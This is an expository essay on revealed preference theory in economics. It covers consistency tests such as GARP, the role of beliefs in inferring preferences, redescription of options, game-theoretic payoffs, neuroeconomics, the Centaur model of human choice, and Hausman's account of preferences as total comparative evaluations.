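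Wong, in *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, disputes that Samuelson's various contributions are consistent with one another. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes revealed preference as a broad framework containing several theories. If Wong is right, Samuelson may have had no single intention across these contributions. The 1938 slogan is strong evidence of what he wanted then, but weak evidence about his later work.

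### How consistent people are

Passing a test of consistency means little if almost any behaviour would pass. If the rice-and-beans shopper had picked a point at random on each day's 5-dollar budget line, she would have had an eight-in-nine chance of passing. Testing more purchases makes it harder to pass by luck, but adding goods makes it easier.

Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example with two budgets in which about 82 per cent of possible choices satisfy GARP when there are two goods and about 95 per cent when there are three. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, this share approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, as long as relative prices stay within bounds and keep differing enough across goods. To violate GARP, someone must concentrate her spending on particular goods,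 and when there are many goods, very few of the possible ways to divide a budget are concentrated enough.

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so researchers usually use the critical cost efficiency index to measure how close people come to passing. The index multiplies every budget by the same fraction to determine what the person could have afforded, and the score is the largest fraction at which the violations disappear. The inconsistent shopper spent 5 dollars each day and rejected a basket that cost 4. Shrinking her budgets to 4 dollars removes the contradiction, so her score is 0.8. A score of 1 normally means a pass, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes an exception when a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one.

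Choi and colleagues (*American Economic Review*, 2014) tested 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel online. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between two accounts on terms that varied from round to round. The computer then chose one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, participants received 25 euro cents for each point that counted in one randomly selected round.

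The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent to remove a typical participant's violations. High-income participants scored 3.3 percentage points above low-income ones, and younger participants scored 5.1 points above older ones. Households had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher. This association changed little when the researchers controlled for other likely influences on wealth, and they took it as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions.

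Consistency is a weak standard, however. A participant who always put every point in the same account would score 1, even though in many rounds she would be buying the more expensive of two equally good chances. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped. The swap should make no difference when both accounts are equally likely to pay, but the average score fell to 0.733.

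In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested whether people who are consistent in one setting are also consistent in another. They gave 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain 22 choices much like the Dutch ones and compared the results with the customers' monthly purchases of meat and vegetables over two years. The average score was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but a person's score in one did not predict their score in the other. In a second experiment with 302 other customers, scores on gambles, sharing money and buying food did correlate, at between 0.25 and 0.41. These results are evidence against treating the Dutch score as a measure of one general ability, but they do not explain its association with wealth.

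The supermarket scores also look less impressive under a stricter test. Chen and colleagues kept each customer's monthly budgets but shuffled her spending shares across months. They counted her as an approximate utility maximiser if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled versions scored higher than her real purchases. In the experiment 77 per cent of people qualified, but in the supermarket only 23 per cent did. A customer who divides her money in roughly the same way every month will score well in any order, so many of the high scores may come from steady habits like the half-and-half rule.

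## Why choices reveal preferences only given beliefs

An economist who tests whether a shopper's purchases are consistent assumes that she knows what is on the shelves, what it costs and what she would be eating. Guala points out that Samuelson linked preference to choice only for consumers with perfect information about their options. According to the chapter *Rationality Preferences and Utility Theory*, when people have complete knowledge, their beliefs match the facts and "nothing need be said about belief". But people rarely have complete knowledge when they choose restaurants, jobs or medicines.

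Guala gives the example of two diners, Tony and Vincent. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he wrongly thinks that Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli, believes that both are open, and goes there too. Someone watching the door sees two identical choices. If she concludes that both men prefer Bella Napoli, she will expect both to come back, but Tony will switch to Vesuvio once he learns that it is open, without any change in his taste in pizza.

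The philosophers Alexander Rosenberg and Daniel Hausman developed the general argument, which Beck calls the argument from belief. People choose based on both their preferences and their beliefs, so two people with different preferences can make the same choice if their beliefs also differ. If preferences were simply choices, we could know Tony's and Vincent's preferences from their choices alone, but we can't. In a case Beck takes from Thoma, Sam mistakes wasabi for avocado cream and eats a whole spoonful. This doesn't show that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful. Similarly, a person who picks the false one of two chatbot answers may do so because they believe it.

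A defender of the choice reading can add beliefs to the conditions of choice. On this version, Tony prefers Vesuvio because he would go there if he believed both restaurants were open. Guala considers this sensible and scientifically correct, but objects that "believed" is the sort of psychological term that behaviourists wanted to remove.

She could try to define belief by behaviour as well. But Tony's walking past Vesuvio is evidence that he thinks it is closed only if he would rather eat there than at Bella Napoli. If he prefers Bella Napoli, he would walk past Vesuvio whether or not he thought it was open. She therefore can't work out either his beliefs or his preferences from his behaviour without already knowing the other.

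### Deriving beliefs and utilities together

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage presented a method that seems to escape this circle by working out beliefs and preferences together from a large enough set of choices. Mongin (2018) traces Savage's concept of probability, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey's earlier one, to a basic model of betting.

In Savage's theory, states are ways the world might turn out, and outcomes are what a person might get. An act assigns an outcome to each state. A bet that pays 10 dollars if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry is an act, and so is leaving home without an umbrella.

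Suppose Carol can have 10 dollars if it rains or 10 dollars if it stays dry. The prize is the same, so if she takes the bet on rain, Savage infers that she thinks rain is more likely than not. An economist can estimate her probability of rain by comparing this bet with bets on coin tosses. Three tosses have eight possible results, and Carol doesn't care which one she bets on. If she would rather bet on rain than on any five of the results, but would rather bet on any six than on rain, her probability of rain is between 5/8 and 6/8, and using more tosses narrows this range.

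Once the states have probabilities, each act is a gamble like the ones von Neumann and Morgenstern considered, and their method supplies the utilities. Savage proved that if Carol's ranking of acts meets his conditions, there is exactly one set of probabilities P, and one set of utilities u apart from their zero point and unit, such that she always ranks acts by their expected utility. For acts that depend only on the weather, this is:

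V = P(rain) · u(what she gets if it rains) + P(dry) · u(what she gets if it stays dry).

The function u in this formula depends on what she gets and not on the weather. Suppose she is indifferent between getting 10 dollars if it rains and getting 20 dollars if it stays dry, and that in either kind of weather each extra dollar adds as much utility as the one before. Savage's method then gives rain a probability of 2/3. But she may think rain and dry weather equally likely and care twice as much about money on a wet day, because she will need a taxi.

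| | Probability of rain | Probability of dry | Utility of a dollar if it rains | Utility of a dollar if dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol thinks rain likelier | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Carol needs a taxi in the rain | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |

A dollar's weight in Carol's choices is its utility in a given kind of weather multiplied by the probability of that weather. The weights for rain and dry weather are 2/3 and 1/3 in the top row, and 1 and 1/2 in the bottom row. In both rows, a dollar in the rain counts twice as much as a dollar in the dry. Every act is worth one and a half times as much in the bottom row as in the top row, so Carol makes the same choices either way, including all her bets on coins. An economist could reproduce these choices with any probability of rain strictly between 0 and 1 by adjusting the utilities to match.

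State independence, the assumption that an outcome has the same utility whichever state occurs, rules out the bottom row. Two of Savage's conditions appear to guarantee it but do not: the ranking of outcomes must be the same in every state, and which of two events a person would rather bet on must not depend on the prize. Carol satisfies both conditions in either row of the table, since she always prefers more money to less and would rather bet on rain whatever the prize. Her choices therefore cannot establish whether a dollar matters equally to her in both kinds of weather, and Savage's probabilities are unique only if we already assume that it does.

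An economist could ask Carol about the taxi, but might try the harder method of separating the two possibilities by showing her a forecast that gives rain a 50 per cent chance. If she had thought rain likelier and now accepts the forecast, she will become indifferent between equal prizes on rain and on dry weather. If she needs a taxi, she will keep betting on rain. But she will also do so if she distrusts the forecast, so the experiment works only if the economist already knows something about her beliefs.

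Defenders of the choice reading can say that Carol's probabilities and utilities only summarise her choices, so the two rows are two ways of writing the same thing. In Thoma's description, the behavioural interpretation treats utilities and probabilities as convenient redescriptions of preference. This is consistent, but it means that Carol's "probability of rain" may not be how likely she thinks rain is. We then cannot learn from Savage's method what Tony thought about Vesuvio's opening hours, which was the information we were missing.

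### Putting beliefs into the options

Thoma does not try to derive beliefs from choices. In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, she accepts that economists need some information about beliefs, but argues that they need it only to describe the options. A preference can still be a pattern of choice, as long as it is choice between options described in a way that fits the chooser's beliefs. Beck sets out her two conditions on such descriptions:

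- A description should be consistent with what the person believes about her possible actions and their consequences, provided those beliefs are consistent with one another.
- It should include any feature she perceives that affects her choice, meaning that in some situations she would choose differently depending on whether she believed the feature was present.

On this account, Tony chose Bella Napoli from a menu that did not include Vesuvio, so his choice reveals nothing about how he compares the two. Vincent chose Bella Napoli from a menu that included both, and Sam chose a spoonful of avocado cream. An economist can describe all three choices without mentioning what anyone likes.

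Guala's complaint about bringing back psychology is a good objection to Samuelson's aims in 1938, but Thoma is not trying to remove mental states in general. She wants economists to be able to stay neutral about what moves people to choose, whether habit, impulse, a sense of obligation or careful calculation. An economist can know that Tony thinks Vesuvio is closed and still be neutral about what moves him to choose.

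Hausman objects that nobody can observe these options in behaviour. On Thoma's description, Vincent chose to eat at Bella Napoli when he could have eaten at Vesuvio, and Tony chose to eat there when he could not. So the two men made different choices, though someone at the door would see no difference. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to admit only choices as evidence, because an economist has to ask Tony what he believed, or find out whether he saw a "closed" sign. It is less of a problem for the choice reading, because a preference could be a pattern of choice even if the pattern is difficult to observe.

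Hausman adds that economists rely on assumptions about preferences when they infer what people believe. If Tony says that Vesuvio is closed, they take him to believe it partly because they assume he wants to tell the truth. Hausman grants that Thoma can reply that economists don't need their own account of how to attribute beliefs. That reply seems fair, since an economist can take Tony's word that Vesuvio is closed without having a theory of honesty.

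Hausman's remaining objection concerns hypothetical choices. The claim that Tony would choose Vesuvio if he believed it was open is a prediction about a choice he has not made. Hausman argues that anyone who makes this prediction must attribute a present disposition to Tony, and that a disposition to choose that depends on a belief is already a mental preference.

The last step of this argument needs more support, because a disposition can depend on a belief without ranking anything. For example, someone may blush whenever she believes that people are watching her. Similarly, Tony may be disposed to go to Vesuvio because he ranks it higher, or because he always turns left at the church unless he thinks Vesuvio is closed. Guala defines preferences as dispositions that depend on belief, but denies that this makes them mental states.

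Beck objects to Thoma's second condition. Suppose Tony's choice depends on whether he believes Vesuvio is open but not on the colour of its front door. Thoma's condition includes the opening hours in the description but not the colour. Beck asks why an economist should distinguish the two, and he thinks the obvious explanation is that Tony's motives respond to one and not the other. If so, an economist who follows the condition is using information about Tony's motives without calling it that.

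Beck compares Thoma's proposal with one by the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli, who would include a feature in the description if the person's preferences can be shown to track it. Beck says that if the two proposals pick out the same features, economists have to look for the same information under both, and the proposals differ only in terminology.

The two accounts might pick out the same features, but an economist could still find those features without looking into anybody's motives. She can repaint the door, or tell Tony that Vesuvio is open, and see where he goes. Similarly, a locksmith can find out which grooves on a key match the pins inside a lock without looking at the pins, by filing the grooves down one at a time and trying the key.

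Beck's point is stronger for features that nobody has varied. A restaurant has far more features than anyone could test, so an economist tests the ones she suspects matter, usually based on ideas about what diners care about. So although Thoma can define preference without mentioning motives, an economist would struggle to measure preferences without guessing at diners' motives.

The dispute depends more on this step than on the argument from belief. Thoma, Hausman and Beck all accept that Tony's dinner reveals nothing about his preference until someone specifies his beliefs. They disagree about whether "this feature affects his choice" describes only when his choices change or also what motivates him. Learning more about his beliefs will not settle that disagreement, because both sides can agree on all of them.

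### When two options count as different

The description of options causes trouble even when nobody has a false belief. In another of Sen's dinner-table examples, a guest can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing. She would like the apple, but she takes nothing, out of politeness. She would have taken the same apple if there had been another in the basket, so her choices violate alpha. Economists call such choices menu-dependent.

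As with the guest who took the medium apple, an economist can make her consistent by describing the options more fully. This ranking fits everything she does:

taking an apple while another remains ≻ taking nothing ≻ taking the last apple.

Thoma's second condition recommends this description, because the guest notices that the apple is the last one and would choose differently if it weren't.

But the new description creates a difficulty for the choice reading. The ranking puts taking an apple while another remains above taking the last apple, but nobody can offer the guest a choice between these, because a basket cannot hold exactly one apple and exactly two at the same time. An economist can infer the comparison by transitivity if taking nothing counts as the same option in both cases. If it doesn't, perhaps because the guest feels more generous declining the only apple than declining one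 of two, this inference fails. The economist could instead ask the guest which of two tables she would rather join, but she might choose a table for the company. On the evaluative reading, the guest can compare the two situations in her mind.

Redescription also has no natural stopping point. Suppose an economist describes every option by naming the whole menu it came from. Let C be any choice function, however strange, and let (X, M) stand for taking X from menu M. Now define

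u(X, M) = 1 if X is in C(M), and 0 if it is not.

On every menu, the person takes exactly the options to which u assigns the highest number, so her choices maximise u. Suppose someone chooses rice over beans, beans over lentils and lentils over rice. If each option's description includes the alternative, "rice when the alternative was beans" and "rice when the alternative was lentils" are different options, and the same goes for beans and lentils. The cycle disappears because no option appears on more than one menu. If the economist also adds the date, even someone who rolls a die for each purchase will be perfectly consistent.

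A theory that fits every possible set of choices predicts nothing. When the person faces a new menu, all the options on it are new too, so we can't use her earlier choices to assign them numbers.

Thoma's second condition does not prevent this. Whenever someone violates alpha, a change in the menu has changed what she picks. If she noticed the change, it is a perceived feature that affects her choice, so it goes into the description and the violation disappears. Thoma might accept this, because she says that decision theory can be useful for anyone who responds consistently to "what they believe or register about their choice environments". But then the consistency conditions by themselves rule out very little, and an economist can make predictions only by choosing a few features in advance and using them repeatedly. If "being the last one" explains why the guest refuses the apple, the guest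 should also refuse the last slice of cake. If she takes it, the economist learns that the description was wrong.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine this defense of the axioms in three major cases, including Sen's. They hold that some of the counterexamples can bear on what it is rational to choose as well as on what people do choose.

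In a response to Baccelli and Mongin's article, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests keeping the simple rule of expected utility and restricting the utility function instead. To model regret, for example, the theorist could treat "winning nothing after turning down a sure 10 dollars" as a separate outcome and require its utility to be that of winning nothing, minus an amount that depends on what the person turned down. The theory would then rule out some choices again. Schwarz reports that Baccelli and Mongin call models of regret like this "utterly unpractical", and he concedes that they may be right.

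In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed restricting the descriptions themselves, so that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple deprives somebody else of it, which is a good reason to care whether it is the last, so the guest faces different outcomes and is not inconsistent. If she took apples on even dates and refused them on odd dates, and nothing else about the apples or the company changed, the outcomes would count as the same and her choices as inconsistent.

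The test makes consistency a real requirement again, but someone has to judge what it is rational to care about, and that judgement can't be inferred from the guest's choices or beliefs. The test also doesn't help those who think people may rationally prefer anything to anything, since for them every difference between outcomes passes it. And it suits a theory of rational choice better than a theory of what people will do. If the guest refuses apples on odd dates out of superstition, Broome would call her inconsistent, but an economist deciding how many apples to buy for the party should take the date into account.

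## Whether games and predictions need preferences in the mind

A shopper gets the basket she picks. In a game, what a player gets also depends on what the other players choose, which makes it harder to define her preferences by her choices.

Suppose Rosa is deciding whether to open a bakery in a town where Karl has the only one. If she opens, Karl can share the market with her or start a price war. The payoffs are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, so they rank gambles as well as outcomes.

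| Outcome | Rosa's payoff | Karl's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa stays out | 2 | 4 |
| Rosa opens and Karl shares | 3 | 2 |
| Rosa opens and Karl starts a price war | 1 | 1 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, starting with the last decision. Once Rosa has opened, Karl gets 2 from sharing and 1 from a price war, so he shares. Rosa foresees this, compares 3 with 2, and opens.

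Rosa's part of the solution depends on how she ranks sharing the market against staying out. She never chooses directly between the two, because she can only open or stay out, and if she opens, Karl decides whether they share. Opening amounts to choosing a shared market only if she foresees that he will share it. Suppose Karl bears grudges and gets 2 from a price war and 1 from sharing. He would then start the war, and Rosa would stay out. Her payoffs haven't changed, but someone who saw only that she stayed out might conclude that she ranks staying out above sharing.

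If Rosa is unsure whether Karl will share, she needs all three of her payoffs to decide. Let p be her probability that he will. She opens if 3p + 1(1 − p) is more than 2, that is, if p is above 1/2. If her payoff from a price war were −1 instead of 1, p would have to be above 3/4. So her decision depends on how much worse a price war is for her than sharing, though only Karl gets to choose between those two.

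Karl's payoff of 4 when Rosa stays out doesn't affect how this game is played, since he never decides whether she opens. It would matter if he could move first, for instance by buying a second oven that made a price war cheap for him. To decide whether to buy it, he would have to compare having the town to himself with sharing it.

Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, retells Hausman's example of the problem from *Pride and Prejudice*. Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, who would then accept or refuse. His payoffs are 3 if she accepts, 1 if she refuses and 2 if he never asks. Darcy cannot choose between being accepted and being refused, even in principle. If preferences were actual choices, he would have no preference between the two, and nobody could write down his payoffs.

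In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) concludes that preferences defined by actual choices cannot be used to define games. In his view, games illustrate especially vividly why economists should not try to avoid referring to subjective states.

### Binmore's one-person problems

The game theorist Ken Binmore replies that payoffs summarise what the players would choose in separate problems with only one decision-maker. His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which Adam and Eve each choose Dove or Hawk without knowing the other's choice. They get 3 each if both choose Dove and 2 each if both choose Hawk. If only one chooses Hawk, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1.

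Binmore fills in Adam's payoffs by asking what Adam would choose if he knew that Eve had chosen Dove, and what he would choose if he knew that she had chosen Hawk. If Adam would choose Hawk in both cases, Binmore gives Hawk the higher payoff in both. On his account, Hawk's payoff is higher because Adam would choose it, so he calls it nonsense to say that Adam chooses Hawk because its payoff is higher.

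The method gets further with Rosa than Hausman's argument might suggest. Suppose she would open if she knew that Karl would share, and would stay out if she knew that he would start a price war. Then sharing ranks above staying out, and staying out ranks above a price war. By transitivity, sharing ranks above a price war, although nobody has offered her that choice. (If she would open in both cases, the two answers would leave sharing and the price war unranked.)

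But the one-person problem may leave out something Rosa cares about. An experimenter could make her certain that Karl will share by telling her that the law forbids him to cut his prices. This makes no difference if she cares only about profit, but if she would also value Karl's goodwill, the experimenter has removed it, because Karl now has no choice. Similarly, Adam might answer Dove with Dove if Eve chose it freely, but with Hawk if a coin toss determined her move.

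Binmore can allow for this by specifying that Eve chose freely. But Adam would then know that she had trusted him, whereas in the game he has to choose without knowing. If he would feel worse about exploiting trust he knows about than trust he only hopes for, the one-person problem gives the wrong payoffs for the game. Lehtinen objects more generally that it is a different game if the other player has already moved. He adds that if such imagined situations could settle how people play the prisoner's dilemma, theorists would also have to consider that both players would choose two Doves over two Hawks.

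Sometimes a better-designed choice solves the problem. Rosa could choose between a town whose baker welcomes newcomers and one whose baker attacks them. Both bakers would act freely, so her choice would show how she ranks goodwill and hostility. Darcy has no equivalent choice, because he wants one particular woman to accept him, and if he decided for her, the acceptance would not be hers.

Lehtinen accepts that payoffs can describe hypothetical choices, but denies that this lets economists find out what the payoffs are. Ray and Zhou (2000), in *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, instead ask when observed outcomes fit subgame perfect equilibrium, a formal relative of backward induction. Lehtinen points out that such tests require watching the players again with some of their options removed. Testing Rosa this way would include a game in which Karl can only share, and the problem about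 goodwill would return.

Payoffs also don't determine what people do unless the theorist adds a solution concept, a rule such as backward induction for getting from payoffs to play. This is easy to miss in the prisoner's dilemma, because Adam does better with Hawk whatever he believes about Eve. If she plays Dove with probability p, he can expect 2p + 2 from Hawk and 2p + 1 from Dove. Rosa, by contrast, has to predict what Karl will do. Binmore himself does not use choices to justify backward induction, because any behaviour in a game like Rosa's would fit it "if we are allowed to fill in the payoffs after the event". For example, if Karl started a price war against his interests, the theorist could record that he liked price wars.

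So games rule out defining preferences by actual choices, but a definition by hypothetical choices can still supply many of the payoffs a game needs. It fails when nobody could offer the choice without changing the outcome, as with Darcy, who can still rank acceptance above refusal in his mind.

### Testing models on choices alone

According to Binmore, about half of inexperienced subjects choose Dove in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. An economist can explain this by fitting a utility function that includes the other player's welfare, or by supposing that the subjects are unconsciously following a norm suited to repeated dealings. Both explanations fit the choices, but Binmore notes that behaviour changes markedly as subjects gain experience. He therefore expects a utility function fitted to beginners to fail to predict what experienced players do.

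Binmore compares the explanations by looking at further choices. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, would allow no other test. Dietrich and List attribute two further claims to them: that theories that imply the same choices are equivalent, and that an economic theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function.

The economics blog Noahpinion (2015) quotes Gul and Pesendorfer's central argument. If a new theory based on brain scans or other non-choice evidence makes new predictions about behaviour, economists can test it on choices. If it makes none, Gul and Pesendorfer think it adds nothing economists need. They also claim that only choices, not a physiological examination, can reveal a person's coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how strongly she avoids risk.

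Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, replies that economists have too many theories and too little evidence to separate them. For example, about a dozen theories explain why people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. Economists could work out and test what each theory implies for asset prices, contracts and so on, but this would take a lot of work. Evidence about how the brain produces these choices could eliminate some theories sooner.

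One of his examples is a game in which one player knows something and sends another player a message about it. Inexperienced senders are more honest than equilibrium theory predicts, perhaps because they feel guilty about lying or because they find it hard to work out how much to lie. Camerer and two colleagues recorded where senders looked and how much their pupils widened, a sign of mental effort or arousal. If senders looked at the other player's payoffs and their pupils widened when they lied, that would fit guilt. Wider pupils without attention to those payoffs would fit difficulty, which the researchers tentatively favoured.

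Camerer concedes that a long series of ordinary experiments could also separate the two explanations. If people are honest because deception is difficult, for example, practice should make them less honest. If such experiments would work, Gul and Pesendorfer are right that choices can test the theories, but pupil measurements might help an economist judge which theory is more likely to be right before anyone has run the experiments.

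Gul and Pesendorfer also complained that neuroeconomists had no example of observing a choice parameter through brain imaging. Camerer cites a 2005 study he co-wrote with Hsu and others, which estimated from people's choices how averse they were to unknown odds. People who were less averse had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The researchers extended this relationship to zero activity and predicted a parameter of 0.85 for patients with damage to that region. They later estimated the parameter from such patients' choices and got 0.82.

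The match is striking, but it is one number for one group. The researchers needed data on choices twice, first to learn what the brain activity indicated and then to check the prediction. Camerer also cites a 2007 study by Knutson and colleagues. He reports that adding brain activity to people's stated preferences modestly improved predictions of what they bought. Bernheim (2008) concludes in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics* that economists often overstate the field's potential contribution, but that it does have some.

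Dietrich and List object more broadly to fixing in advance what counts as evidence in economics, since other sciences have gained new kinds of evidence as their instruments improved. *How mindless is standard economics really?* goes further, arguing that standard economics already uses non-choice evidence because it has content that no general choice procedure can reveal. Darcy's payoff from being accepted looks like an example of such content.

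Dietrich and List apply their argument to the guest who politely takes the medium apple. She may have complicated preferences about apples in different settings, or a norm of politeness may restrict what she takes. Her choices fit both explanations. An economist could ask for her reasons, or check which explanation fits better with what is known about manners elsewhere.

Gul and Pesendorfer could accept her answer as a clue to choices not yet observed. They would have to reject it if both explanations predicted the same choices in every possible case, because on their view the two would then be one theory. Dietrich and List hold that there could still be a fact about her reasons. More accurate predictions of her choices could not settle this.

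### Predicting without a ranking

To predict choices, an economist needs something that carries over from old cases to new ones. When the new case closely resembles the old ones, a habit is enough, such as a person always spending half their money on rice.

Choices between new options are harder to predict from past choices. In Hausman's example, a person's vote between two earlier candidates helps to predict her vote between two new ones only as far as it indicates what she thinks of the new candidates' policies and personalities. Camerer makes a similar point about new products, which may share few features with anything people have bought before.

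Hausman is right that a list of past choices alone would not be enough here. But an economist could score each candidate on features such as tax policy and age, and use earlier votes to estimate the weight of each feature. She needs the weights to stay stable and the features that matter to be included. The weights don't have to correspond to anything in the voter's mind for the calculation to work, although a lasting ranking there would explain why they stayed stable.

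Centaur, a language model tuned on human choices, makes predictions without any stated ranking. Binz and colleagues introduced it in their 2025 *Nature* paper, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Llama, an open language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. The collection includes more than 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. Centaur assigns probabilities to a participant's next response, given the text of the experiment up to that point.

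Binz and colleagues tested the model on participants whose data they had kept out of training. In almost every experiment, it predicted their choices better than existing cognitive models, including those designed for particular tasks. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure.

Critics doubt that Centaur works as people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to give the same answer every time. Centaur should have done so if it was following the text, but it still predicted the original participants' choices better than specialised cognitive models on several tasks. It may have learned patterns in sequences of answers, such as how often people repeat an answer,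 that have little to do with the options themselves.

This criticism matters for both the choice and evaluative readings, since both take preferences to compare options. A model might predict that someone will press the left key because she has just pressed it twice. That prediction relies on a pattern in her behaviour, which need not reflect a preference for whatever the left key stands for.

Even if Centaur's predictions did respond to the options, their accuracy would not support the choice reading. A defender of that reading could try to extract preferences from the predicted choices, if they were consistent enough, but a defender of the evaluative reading could reply that rankings in the participants' minds caused the choices and that the model learned to predict the rankings' effects. A person can similarly predict when her neighbour will leave for work by listening for his kettle,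 without knowing his reasons for going. We can use Centaur to predict choices without assuming preferences, but this doesn't establish what preferences are or whether the participants had any.

Centaur does raise some doubt about one argument for mentalism. Dietrich and List argue that scientists should accept as real whatever their best theories have to assume, and that the best theories of economic decisions assume beliefs and preferences. If the best theory were just the most accurate predictor, a model like Centaur could undermine the second premise. But they also want a theory to match the processes that produce choices, and accurate predictions alone can't show that Centaur does.

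## Preference as a total comparative evaluation

Hausman thinks a preference cannot be a pattern of choice. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) restates and defends the alternative account he gave in a 2012 book. He develops it by studying economics rather than people's minds, asking what preferences would have to be for the standard axioms, and the way economists use them, to make sense. On his account, preferences must be "the sort of thing of which these axioms could be true", but the axioms do not define preferences, because a preference that violates one of them is still a preference.

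### Five axioms and what follows from them

Textbooks usually state only completeness and transitivity. Hausman adds three axioms that he thinks economists rely on, often without listing them:

- Context independence: whether someone prefers A to B does not change from one setting to another or depend on what else is on offer.
- Stability: her preferences stay largely the same over the period an economist is trying to explain or predict.
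- Choice determination: she never chooses an option when she knows she could have one she prefers, and if she prefers one available option to all the others, she chooses it.

He infers the most from choice determination, the assumption that a person always chooses the highest-ranked option she knows she can have. If this holds, her preferences must move her to act and must include everything that affects her choice apart from her beliefs and constraints. A ranking by enjoyment or personal advantage would leave out some of these influences, since people choose things for other reasons too.

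Completeness and transitivity imply that preferences, unlike wants, are comparative. The two axioms also seem to require a great deal of thought. To rank every possible job consistently, for example, a person would have to weigh pay against colleagues, commuting and much else thousands of times. Hausman concludes that nobody does this and that the axioms are idealizations, simplifications that are close enough to the truth for some purposes. Someone choosing among a few shortlisted cars might well rank them all consistently and keep to that ranking until she buys one.

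Hausman uses context independence and the first two axioms to work out what people's preferences would have to compare. Jack may want two scoops of ice cream rather than one, but not after a large dinner, while on a diet, or when the second scoop might drip on his suit. So he has no context-independent preference between one scoop and two. To satisfy context independence, he would have to rank complete states of the world, such as two that differ only in how many scoops he eats. Nobody chooses dessert this way, so Hausman treats this requirement as an idealization too.

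If preferences are stable, an economist can use this week's preferences to predict next week's choices. Hausman draws no separate conclusion from their stability about what preferences are.

### Total, subjective, comparative, evaluation

Hausman calls a preference a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks options, and subjective because it ranks them as the person understands them. When Sam mistook wasabi for avocado cream, he ranked the spoonful as avocado cream.

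A total ranking compares options in every respect the person considers relevant, whereas a partial ranking compares them in only one. In the chapter *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, Hausman (2012) gives the example of Margaret Thatcher, the former British prime minister. She might object to government health care on ideological grounds but favour strengthening the National Health Service on political grounds. To reach a total ranking, she has to weigh these and any other considerations she thinks relevant against each other.

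"Total" also contrasts with "overall". Suppose a woman says, "I'd prefer the cinema, but I promised to go to my sister's concert." She may have compared the film and the concert in many respects, but she treats the promise as something that competes with her preference. Hausman would call her preference for the cinema an overall evaluation. Her total evaluation includes the promise, so if she goes to the concert knowing that she could see the film, she prefers going to the concert. (Sen disagrees, because he thinks commitment can lead people to choose against their preferences.)

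Lehtinen (2013), in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, lists four reasons Hausman gives for using "preference" only in the total sense. The total sense reflects what economists do, separates what preferences are from what they depend on, roughly matches everyday usage, and lets economists use game theory and expected utility theory to predict choices. Lehtinen gives the last reason the most weight. If the woman's payoffs left out her promise, a game theorist could not use them to predict where she would go. The appeal to everyday usage is weaker, and Hausman now concedes that the total sense is "at odds with how most non-economists think" about what determines choices. He calls the total sense a modelling choice that suits prediction and explanation but is a poor way to understand how people deliberate.

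In the 2012 chapter, an "evaluation" is a judgment that one thing is better than another in some regard. Lehtinen likewise describes Hausman's evaluations as closer to judgments than to feelings.

### Preferences among actions and among consequences

Economists would explain very little if they could say only that people choose what they prefer. Saying that David sold his shares because he preferred to, for example, hardly explains the sale. Hausman therefore distinguishes final preferences, which rank actions, from preferences among the consequences of those actions, which Decancq calls distal preferences.

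In *Rationality Preferences and Utility Theory*, Hausman uses investors whose company settles a lawsuit to show that how people rank actions depends on their beliefs as well as on how they rank outcomes. Suppose an investor can sell a share now for 50 dollars or keep it until a court decides the case. She expects it to be worth 80 dollars if the company wins and 30 if it loses, and she gives the company a 30 per cent chance of winning. If she cares only about the average amount she will get, keeping the share is worth 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30, or 45 dollars, so she prefers to sell. Then the company settles, and she prefers to keep the share because she now expects it to be worth 60 dollars. She still ranks amounts of money the same way, but her ranking of the two actions has changed because her beliefs have.

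Hausman interprets expected utility theory and game theory as accounts of how people get from preferences among consequences to preferences among actions. He interprets multi-attribute utility theory similarly, since it derives a ranking of cars, for instance, from the values a buyer gives to price, speed and safety. Decancq objects that this may only shift the problem back a level, because it leaves unexplained where the preferences among consequences come from.

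### Angner's criticism

Hausman wrote in his book that a complete and transitive ranking must result from "an unmodeled process of exhaustive comparative evaluation". Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, takes this to commit economists to a theory that people form preferences by combining many partial evaluations. He argues that there is little evidence of such a theory in economics. The economists who developed postwar preference theory refused to explain where preferences come from, and the accounts of preference formation that practising economists favour do not involve this kind of weighing. Angner adds that cognitive science has fairly conclusively refuted the idea that preferences require so much evaluation.

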